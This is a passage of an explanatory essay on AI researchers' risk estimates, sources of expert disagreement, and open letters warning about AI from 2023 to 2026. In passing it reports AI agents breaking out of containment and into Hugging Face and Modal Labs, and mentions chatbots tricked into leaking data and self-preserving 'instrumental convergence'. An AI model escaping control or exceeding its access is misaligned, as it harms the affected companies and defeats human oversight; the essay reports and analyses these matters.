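Commentators easily misread such figures. The median of 5 per cent in the 2016 survey means only that half of the researchers put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent or more. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created* misreports this as half of them considering extinction overwhelmingly likely, but a researcher who answered 6 per cent thinks that extinction will probably not happen.

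AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the survey. The organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
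| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which all occupations have an even chance of being fully automatable | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled in a year, which probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few people change their answers. In 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, across three wordings, 51 per cent did. The mean rose by only about 2 percentage points.

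The researchers also judged how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2023, false information such as deepfakes alarmed 86 per cent of them, more than any other scenario, including extinction, according to the news site DailyAI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey 83 per cent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent were that concerned about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations, and about growing inequality. Only 46 per cent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

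These answers do not contradict the high estimates for extinction. A researcher who thinks that extinction has a 10 per cent chance and that deepfakes are certain to cause trouble may call both worrying but feel surer about deepfakes. The gap widens when people have to name a single concern. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. A campaigner who says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster for humanity and a critic who says that hardly any of them put it first can both be right, because researchers can give a disaster that probability without it being their main concern.

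The researchers were also divided on how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly, and 29 per cent if it continued at the current pace. They agreed much more on AI safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

### The effect of wording

The widest gap in the AI Impacts surveys is between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. In 2024 the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of their being able to take over every occupation at 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, but a similar gap has appeared in every survey since 2016.

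Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have brought difficulties to mind. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although they were asked only when replacing them would be feasible. People could therefore quote the same survey to warn that experts expect AI to outperform humans at everything by 2042 or to reply that full automation is more than seventy years away, although neither date is a forecast of job loss.

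The format of the question also affects forecasts. In 2023 some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given probability of being able to do every task, while others gave the probability for a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 17-year gap between formats is much larger than the shift from 2047 to 2042 between surveys.

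For extinction, the effect of wording is smaller but still noticeable. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to how the surveys frame the subject and point to links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The 2023 results give her some support, since the median answer was at least 5 per cent on all four questions, one about the overall value of the future and three more directly about extinction. But asking four similar questions cannot correct for a bias that affects all of them, such as the tendency to give a small round number to any possibility that an interviewer takes seriously.

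### Who answers the surveys?

About 90 per cent of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how common worry is. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as others. The share who put the risk at 10 per cent or more might then be about 20 per cent, not the 40 per cent it appeared to be.

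In an invented example of this effect, 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If 30 per cent of those 200 reply but only 10 per cent of the other 800 do, the respondents are 60 worried researchers and 80 others. The worried then make up 43 per cent of respondents, compared with 20 per cent of all the researchers. The example shows only that the bias could be large. Even the corrected figure would mean that one AI researcher in five sees at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

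*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may also be biased the other way, by over-representing researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for bias by comparing how different groups of researchers responded. This check can detect an imbalance between countries or career stages, for example, but it cannot show what people who never answered think.

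The Delphi study has a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues can trace invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may worry more than most experts do.

Self-selection can greatly raise a group's estimate of the risk. Before a public event on existential risk from AI at Harvard University, attendees gave a mean probability of 50.5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the question also differed slightly.

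The most recent poll is also the weakest. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, in October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Most saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society. Nearly two-thirds still found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the poll cannot show whether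 opinion has shifted since 2024.

### Why do experts disagree?

The participants in the Delphi study agreed much more about who would suffer from AI than about how badly. They judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable, and gave primary responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. On severity, they differed most over the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks with observable precedents, such as cybercrime. Better data could settle some of these disputes, but other researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement in what experts know, how they reason and whom they work with.

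Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Only 21 per cent of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

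Field's result could mean that experts dismiss the danger because they have not met the arguments for it, or that researchers who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to learn its vocabulary. But experts can be concerned without knowing the term, as many must have been among the 78 per cent in the same survey who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

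*Why They Disagree* (2025) examines arguments instead of knowledge. It uses several language models to break what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of reasoning, then sorts the premises into definitions, facts, causal claims, and moral values. An economist might argue that past machines created new jobs, that AI is a machine like the others, and that AI will therefore create new jobs. A critic can accept the first premise and reject the second.

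By this analysis, people who disagree about existential risk differ mainly over whether engineers can design a complex system to behave as intended or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned. Those who disagree about employment differ over whether theories drawn from earlier technologies still apply to AI. Moral values account for little of either dispute. If so, evidence could in principle bring the two sides closer, for example by showing how reliably developers can predict what a new model will do.

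However, podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and language models may misread a casual remark. The analysis also focuses more on whether a harm will occur than on how much it matters, and people who agree on how likely each harm is may still rank harms differently.

Experts may also disagree because they rarely work with people who hold other views. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from major conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

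If the two communities were equal in size and researchers chose partners at random, half of all collaborations would be between members of the same community. If one community had four-fifths of the researchers, 68 per cent would be. The measured figure of 83.1 per cent is about 33 percentage points above the first baseline and 15 above the second.

A larger difficulty is that Roytburg and Miller used keywords to assign papers to the communities. A paper on preventing a chatbot from producing racist abuse might use either community's vocabulary, and a computer scientist who writes about "alignment" may have no interest in extinction. Of the researchers with two or more papers, 51 per cent count as mixed, a share too high for two closed camps. The study is therefore better evidence that research topics form clusters than that researchers do. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* argues more broadly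 that dividing the field into "ethics" and "safety" misrepresents its many overlapping positions.

Some of the disagreement persists because few people can see the relevant evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already proceeding very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The claim matters for estimates of how soon extreme risks might arise. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important data because it said the data could help competitors. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and fears that rapid self-improvement could end with AI systems overpowering humanity, agreed that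 the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

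## In what order do public warnings name the harms?

In surveys, every expert rates the same list of harms, but people who write public warnings choose which harms to name, in what order and with what dates. These choices differed greatly across nine well-known warnings from 2023 to 2026.

The earliest of these warnings is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. It is dated 22 March, and Fortune (2023) reported a week later that more than 1,100 people had signed it. At the start of May, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the New York Times why he had left Google. The Center for AI Safety issued its one-sentence statement at the end of that month, and Amodei testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July.

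In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at essentially every cognitive task. Three of the four warnings from 2026 come from people who work at AI companies. Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. On 28 July, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatories when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Jurkovic's letter, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones", followed on 26 November, according to A1.ro's *Un cercetător avertizează că 2027 ar putea aduce o criză mai gravă* (2026).

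| Date | Author and text | Harms in the order named | Time given | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Propaganda and untruth; automation of all jobs; nonhuman minds that replace people; loss of control of civilisation | None | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Hinton, New York Times interview | False images, video and text; lost jobs; a threat to humanity, and autonomous weapons | Immediate; "in time"; further ahead | No further scaling until scientists know whether they can control the technology |
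| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, one-sentence statement | Extinction | None | Global priority for reducing the risk |
| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate testimony | Privacy, copyright, bias and false information; large-scale destruction, especially through biology; loss of control, at worst a threat to all humanity | Now; in two to three years; long term | A secure supply chain for AI, testing and auditing of new models, and money for research on testing |
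| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence | In the preamble: economic obsolescence and disempowerment; lost freedom, dignity and control; national security risks; extinction | Companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI acting on aims of its own; misuse for destruction; misuse to seize power; economic disruption; indirect effects | Powerful AI possibly in one to two years; no separate dates | Voluntary measures by companies and limited laws |
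| July 2026 | Company employees, "Pacing the Frontier" | AI progress that outruns people's ability to understand or control it | Automated AI research may be close | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development |
| September 2026 | Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier" | "Serious" risks from rapid progress, as AI begins to improve itself | Self-improvement already starting | Outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on pace, global cooperation |
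| November 2026 | Jurkovic, letter to his family | Financial damage from hacking; deaths; loss of almost all jobs | 2026; 2027; within ten years | Household supplies and stricter international rules |

Hinton, Jurkovic and Amodei, in his testimony, arranged harms from earliest to latest. The pause letter, the preamble of the Statement on Superintelligence and *The Adolescence of Technology* list harms in no strict order. The Center for AI Safety and "Pacing the Frontier" each named a single harm. Swapping jobs and propaganda in the pause letter would not change its meaning, but moving biological weapons ahead of biased software would contradict Amodei's testimony.

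### Ladders in time

Hinton's immediate concern was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until ordinary people could no longer tell what was true. He also expected AI to upend the job market, taking over drudgery first and perhaps more later. Further ahead, he feared systems that learn unexpected behaviour from the vast amounts of data they analyse, as well as autonomous weapons. He gave no date for these later dangers, but he no longer believed, as he once had, that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away.

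In Hinton's account, the harms share a cause, which is that AI keeps becoming more capable. He did not claim that each harm causes the next, though a ladder can give that impression. False photos do not put people out of work, and job loss in the interview is a harm in itself, with no role in bringing about the threat to humanity. If growing capability leads to both false images and loss of control, labelling helps only with the images. A request like Hinton's, to stop scaling up AI until scientists understand whether they can control the result, is then more logical.

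Amodei's testimony has the clearest dates. He extrapolated his medium-term risk from what models could already do. They could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, though unreliably, and he expected them to supply much more within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. He was predicting a capability, so the absence of a mass attack does not refute him, but dated claims like his can at least be checked. In November 2026 Jurkovic still placed biological weapons among the dangers ahead, according to Sakshi Post's *AI's Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future*.

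Jurkovic began with the worst outcome, telling his family that for the first time he was not sure they would live to see another Thanksgiving. *Worse than Covid?* reports that he then went through the harms in chronological order. The damage from the year's hacks had been mostly financial, but he feared massive harm and deaths in 2027, and then the loss of almost all jobs within ten years. He gave a chance of about 20 per cent that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, which could mean anything from a prolonged blackout to extinction.

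He lists the harms in order of time rather than severity, since unemployment comes after death. He also put the risk to humanity at 50 per cent by 2030, so much of the danger to survival falls before the end of the ten years he allows for jobs to disappear. The forecast about jobs presumably applies only if people are still alive. The job losses he forecasts cannot lead to the earlier deaths, although unemployment that began sooner could still weaken people's hold on power.

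A causal link between the hacking and the deaths is more plausible. Sakshi Post reports that he feared AI attacks on critical infrastructure, which would require much the same skills as the break-ins. Better containment of AI agents might therefore reduce both the hacking and the deaths. It would not help workers or stop governments from giving machines too much control over important decisions, which was another of his fears.

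Jurkovic's practical advice helps only with the smaller harms. Two weeks of food and water and some cash would help a family through a failure of online banking or the water supply, but they would help little during a decade of mass unemployment and not at all against human extinction. For the larger dangers, he wanted stricter international rules, citing the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation.

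### Lists of equals

The pause letter asks whether "we" should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation. The questions grow in scale, but none depends on the one before and none has a date. The question about jobs includes "the fulfilling ones", which implies that work matters for more than pay. Here too, the letter presents job loss as a harm in itself. The next question, about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", concerns humanity's place in the world, not employment.

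The letter's later demands separate the harms more clearly than its questions do. It calls for watermarks to help people recognise AI-made content, which would address propaganda, and for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, which would address job losses. Its demands for public funding of safety research and tracking of large pools of computing power mostly concern loss of control. It also calls for new regulators, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI, which could apply to all four harms.

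The pause would have affected the four harms unequally. It covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so during the six months people could still have used existing models to produce propaganda, and employers could still have used them to automate work. If loss of control requires stronger models, it cannot begin until somebody trains them. The letter's main remedy therefore suits its last question best, even though the wording of the four questions does not put that one first. The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

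The Statement on Superintelligence lists the harms in its preamble, starting with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment". Of the nine warnings, it comes closest to treating the replacement of workers as part of a loss of power, but it doesn't explain how one would lead to the other. The text that people signed names no harms. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

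The two conditions cover different harms. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners could satisfy the scientists and still leave most people without paid work. Only the second condition, public support, would let people reject it for that reason. Neither condition would protect a translator or a clerk from losing work to AI that falls short of superintelligence.

Amodei builds the list in *The Adolescence of Technology* on a thought experiment. Around 2027 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears, with perhaps 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and all working at many times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about:

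1. The country may have hostile aims of its own.
2. It may follow instructions, in which case terrorists could use some of its members.
3. A dictator or a rogue company may control it and use it to dominate the world.
4. It may pose no security threat at all and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth radically, simply by taking part in the economy.
5. The speed of change may itself destabilise the world.

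Amodei lists these harms as equals, in that each has its own section and none is dated separately. But the order has a logic, because he reaches economic disruption by assuming that the first three dangers are absent. The harms also call for different and sometimes conflicting remedies. Training AI to obey more reliably reduces the danger from its own aims but also makes it more useful to a terrorist or a dictator. Neither obedience nor a well-meaning owner prevents unemployment. On this account, job loss remains after every security problem has been solved, which fits the Delphi study's finding that inequality and unemployment stayed among the most likely catastrophes even with precautions.

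His requests in January were cautious. He wanted companies to take voluntary measures and governments to pass limited rules while they learned whether the evidence justified stronger ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wanted to start with legislation requiring every frontier AI company to be transparent about its practices. He warned that regulation often backfires and acknowledged that people who doubt the risks might be right.

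### A single harm

The Center for AI Safety's statement names only extinction. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that governments should be involved, but it doesn't recommend a treaty, a law or a pause. Readers readily assume it does. The headline of Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) includes a request for limits that isn't in the statement.

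A warning can name one harm without denying the others. The statement's preamble, part of which the playwright Elaine Romero reproduced in *Kill Your Computer* (2023), acknowledges a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" before turning to the most severe. A signatory could have signed while thinking bias or unemployment more pressing most of the time.

"Pacing the Frontier" also concerns one harm, but it describes how that harm could come about. The text, which thezvi prints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, starts from leading AI companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then speed up the development of better ones. Nobody can predict by how much, and the signatories see a real risk that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to gain time for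 security measures and oversight.

They describe competition as the obstacle. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everybody slowed down. This prisoner's dilemma explains why employees of private companies are asking a government for help. They request US support for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, which might include a reliable way to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

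The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories do not say who would decide whether it was necessary. The text does not mention jobs. Slower AI research might delay labour replacement, but people worried mainly about employment would probably also ask for changes to taxes, training or unemployment insurance.

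### What the order cannot show

The order in which someone names harms is poor evidence of which one matters most to them. When Amodei spoke to senators in 2023, he named privacy and bias first and the threat to humanity last, but he said he wanted to concentrate on the medium-term risks between them because they combined imminence with severity.

Journalists sometimes choose the order in which a warning's harms appear. A newspaper reporter set the order of Hinton's fears, and many readers learned of Jurkovic's through news stories that cut and rearranged his letter. Summaries can also remove the order. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning that superhuman intelligence would cause "civilization-level damage" unless people intervened quickly. That phrase merges Amodei's five risks into one and leaves out his view that the odds of overcoming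 them are good.

The order in which a warning lists harms doesn't show how likely they are, either. Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He puts the danger of AI with its own aims first, but he rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks people who make that argument mistake a vague claim about incentives for proof. He defends the weaker claim that AI behaves unpredictably for many reasons and that some of this behaviour could be both persistent and destructive.

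Explicit statements in a warning, and requests that address one harm but not another, are better evidence of its writers' priorities or views on causes than the order in which it lists harms. The pause letter's request for watermarks shows a concern with false content more clearly than the placement of propaganda first in its list.

### Did the warnings change between 2023 and 2026?

In 2023 the pause letter, Hinton's interview and Amodei's testimony all named false information in their first group of harms. It is not a separate item in the five risks of *The Adolescence of Technology*, in "Pacing the Frontier", or in the sequence of harms in Jurkovic's letter, which begins with hacked companies. Yet it was still among AI researchers' most widespread concerns in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

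The move towards automated AI research is easier to establish. The pause letter objects to a race to "ever-larger" models, which people build by adding computing power. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, and that it might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. "Pacing the Frontier", from July, is entirely about automated research, and in September Amodei wrote that self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry". The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, but by 2026 companies could point to their own work as evidence.

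Public warnings differ in how much they rely on security incidents. State lawmakers base their argument directly on such incidents in a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They call the behaviour of AI models a "warning shot", say that much of the digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot prevent models from going rogue, and conclude that coordinated pacing is likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

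"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Journalists connected the two events, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Jack Clark of Anthropic introduced the statement in his newsletter with the words "After the warning shots come the pleas". But the statement does not mention any incident, and its argument does not depend on one. The incident may have persuaded people to sign. It affected Altman, who called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt its defences.

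Amodei's three warnings allow the best comparison over time because they share an author. His 2023 testimony placed loss of control in the long term, and his January 2026 essay listed AI with its own aims first. This change in order proves little, since he arranged the testimony by when the harms might arrive and the essay by logic. The change in timing is better evidence, because the essay tied a danger he had called long-term to a kind of AI that might arrive in one to two years.

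His requests changed too. In January he wrote that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September he was calling for slower development. The news agency ANI reported three steps for achieving this: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. ABC News notes that the essay followed newly disclosed autonomous cyberattacks by AI. The attacks may have given him the evidence he wanted, but faster progress on automated research could equally have changed his mind.

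The requests did not become steadily stronger across the nine warnings. The 2023 pause letter called on companies to stop training certain models immediately, and the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban. The 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for much less, which probably made it easier for employees to sign. The people behind the warnings also changed. The pause letter's signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, while the 2026 statement came from people inside the companies, who see AI write code every day. Part of the apparent shift from jobs and propaganda to automated research may therefore reflect who wrote the warnings.

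## How did researchers receive the open letters?

Researchers objected that the open letters named the wrong harm, proposed the wrong remedy, came from people with interests of their own, or rested on weak evidence. Critics raised all four objections within about ten days of the pause letter's date in March 2023.

### The pause letter and the work it cited

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the Future of Life Institute personally approached leading researchers and people in industry, and that hundreds had signed its open letter weeks before publication. The number of signatories passed 50,000 in less than two months.

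The letter first claimed that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cited research in a footnote. Some of the researchers it cited objected at once. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had argued in a 2022 paper with Benjamin Bucknall that existing AI could make dangers such as climate change and nuclear war harder to manage. She told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to do this. She took existential risk seriously but expected it to arise differently, and a pause limited to models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have addressed the existing systems that worried her.

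The footnote also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. (A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings together plausible text without understanding it.) On 31 March the four published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and noted that they had made similar ones in 2021. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from these proposals. In their view the harms come from companies that exploit workers, take other people's data, spread large amounts of synthetic media and concentrate power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

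Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that citing researchers implied only that they supported the specific sentence, not the whole letter. He added that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention. His first answer may be enough for Dori-Hacohen, who could accept that very capable systems would be dangerous. "Stochastic Parrots" denies that language models have the human-like intelligence the sentence presupposes, so the answer fails for that paper. Bender stressed that the risks it described had never come from AI being too powerful.

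Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, signed the letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company. Tegmark dismissed the idea that Musk wanted to hold back his competitors, and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Musk's interests are a good reason to discount his signature, but they have little bearing on the signatures of academics who had no AI company to protect.

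### Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative list

The most systematic critique came from two computer scientists at Princeton. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety are three of the main risks of AI. They argued that in each case the letter described a speculative version of the problem and ignored one already hurting people.

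The letter warned of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that propaganda is harder to distribute than to write, and that capable open models had been available for some time without being prominently used to produce it. They worried more about people trusting chatbots too much. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

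On work, they thought the letter had accepted OpenAI's advertising. It relied on OpenAI's own paper about GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, but a high score on a bar exam is poor evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job. They called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a seller's exaggerations. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, and gave two current examples. Image generators used artists' work without payment, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.

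On safety, these researchers prioritised security flaws over the loss of civilisation. Users had already tricked nearly every chatbot into revealing confidential details. With existing models, an attacker might similarly hijack an AI assistant to leak its owner's data or shut down systems, and might even spread a worm from one assistant to the next.

These examples led them to object to a pause in training, which does nothing for an artist whose work is already in a model. They also doubted that anyone could contain language models as governments contain nuclear weapons, because models are far cheaper to build and the knowledge is widespread. A compressed version of one of Meta's models already ran on a 2020 laptop. Instead, they recommended product safety and consumer protection rules adapted to each use of AI.

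The events of 2026 support part of this critique. Kapoor and Narayanan expected new risks to come from connecting models to other software, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage through such connections. But the two also treated security as a problem of existing models, separate from worries about more capable ones. OpenAI's agents escaped by finding a previously unknown vulnerability (Fortune, 2026), which was well beyond the ability of chatbots in 2023. Greater capability made the security problem worse, so the "real" and "speculative" harms were less separate than Kapoor and Narayanan implied.

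### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

Critics and journalists often assumed that the signatories believed what was in the letter. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories whether they did. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest by filling in a form.

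Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

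The researchers signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Several hoped to reach the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had governments in mind because he thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted to reach the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders declared AI too important to leave to the free market.

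They worried mostly about near-term harms. Vardi feared more and better phishing emails. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, worried about political manipulation, and Phillip Isola of MIT about military use. Many were concerned about job losses. A few shared the fear for human survival expressed in the letter, among them the software researcher James Koppel, who said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take AI risks more seriously.

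Some signatories therefore agreed with the letter's critics about most of its content. Baeza-Yates objected to the letter's request and its reasons much as Kapoor and Narayanan did, yet he signed it and they wrote a rebuttal. They disagreed about the effects of publicity, which a person's view of AI does not settle. He expected the prominent names to give the letter public impact, while they expected the letter to crowd out better proposals.

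The study is small and informal. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed. About three-quarters of the people they emailed contributed nothing, and those who did may have been especially keen to explain their reservations. Participants answered after weeks of public criticism, when they had reason to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages. All but one of the people quoted from the interviews had signed, so the study cannot show how signatories differed from researchers who refused. It is still good evidence that signing the pause letter did not imply a belief in extinction, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish that, but it cannot show what share of the 50,000 signatories held such a belief.

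### Twenty-two words about extinction

The organisers of the next letter, published in May 2023, left out nearly everything that people could disagree about. The statement has 22 words and proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message. The organisers also wanted researchers who privately worried about extinction to learn how many of their colleagues did too.

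The approach succeeded in collecting signatures. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had not signed the pause letter, but all three signed the statement, as did Hinton and Bengio. Signing required little of the executives, since a call for "global priority" did not oblige any company to stop anything.

The statement's brevity also left critics with little to examine except its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, objected that the comparison gave a hypothetical danger the credibility of familiar ones. She called it misdirection because it drew attention away from bias, legal problems and the use of people's data without consent. Her point about the comparison has some merit. Pandemics have killed millions of people and have a long record to study, but the statement gives no reason to think that AI belongs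 in the same class, so readers have to find reasons elsewhere or trust the people who signed it.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, said in the same month that far more active researchers focused on current risks than on existential ones. Her description is consistent with the survey in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. But that finding does not count against the statement, which is only that the risk deserves priority alongside others.

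Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued against the statement in an article she wrote with Bender for Scientific American that August. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the dangers that deserved attention. They also criticised the evidence, arguing that much of the research from AI companies is impossible to reproduce because the companies keep the details secret.

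In response to the charge of neglect, Hendrycks wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be as reckless to focus only on present harms as to ignore them. Neither his reply nor Luccioni's criticism establishes whether attention to one harm actually reduces attention to another.

### From red lines to pacing

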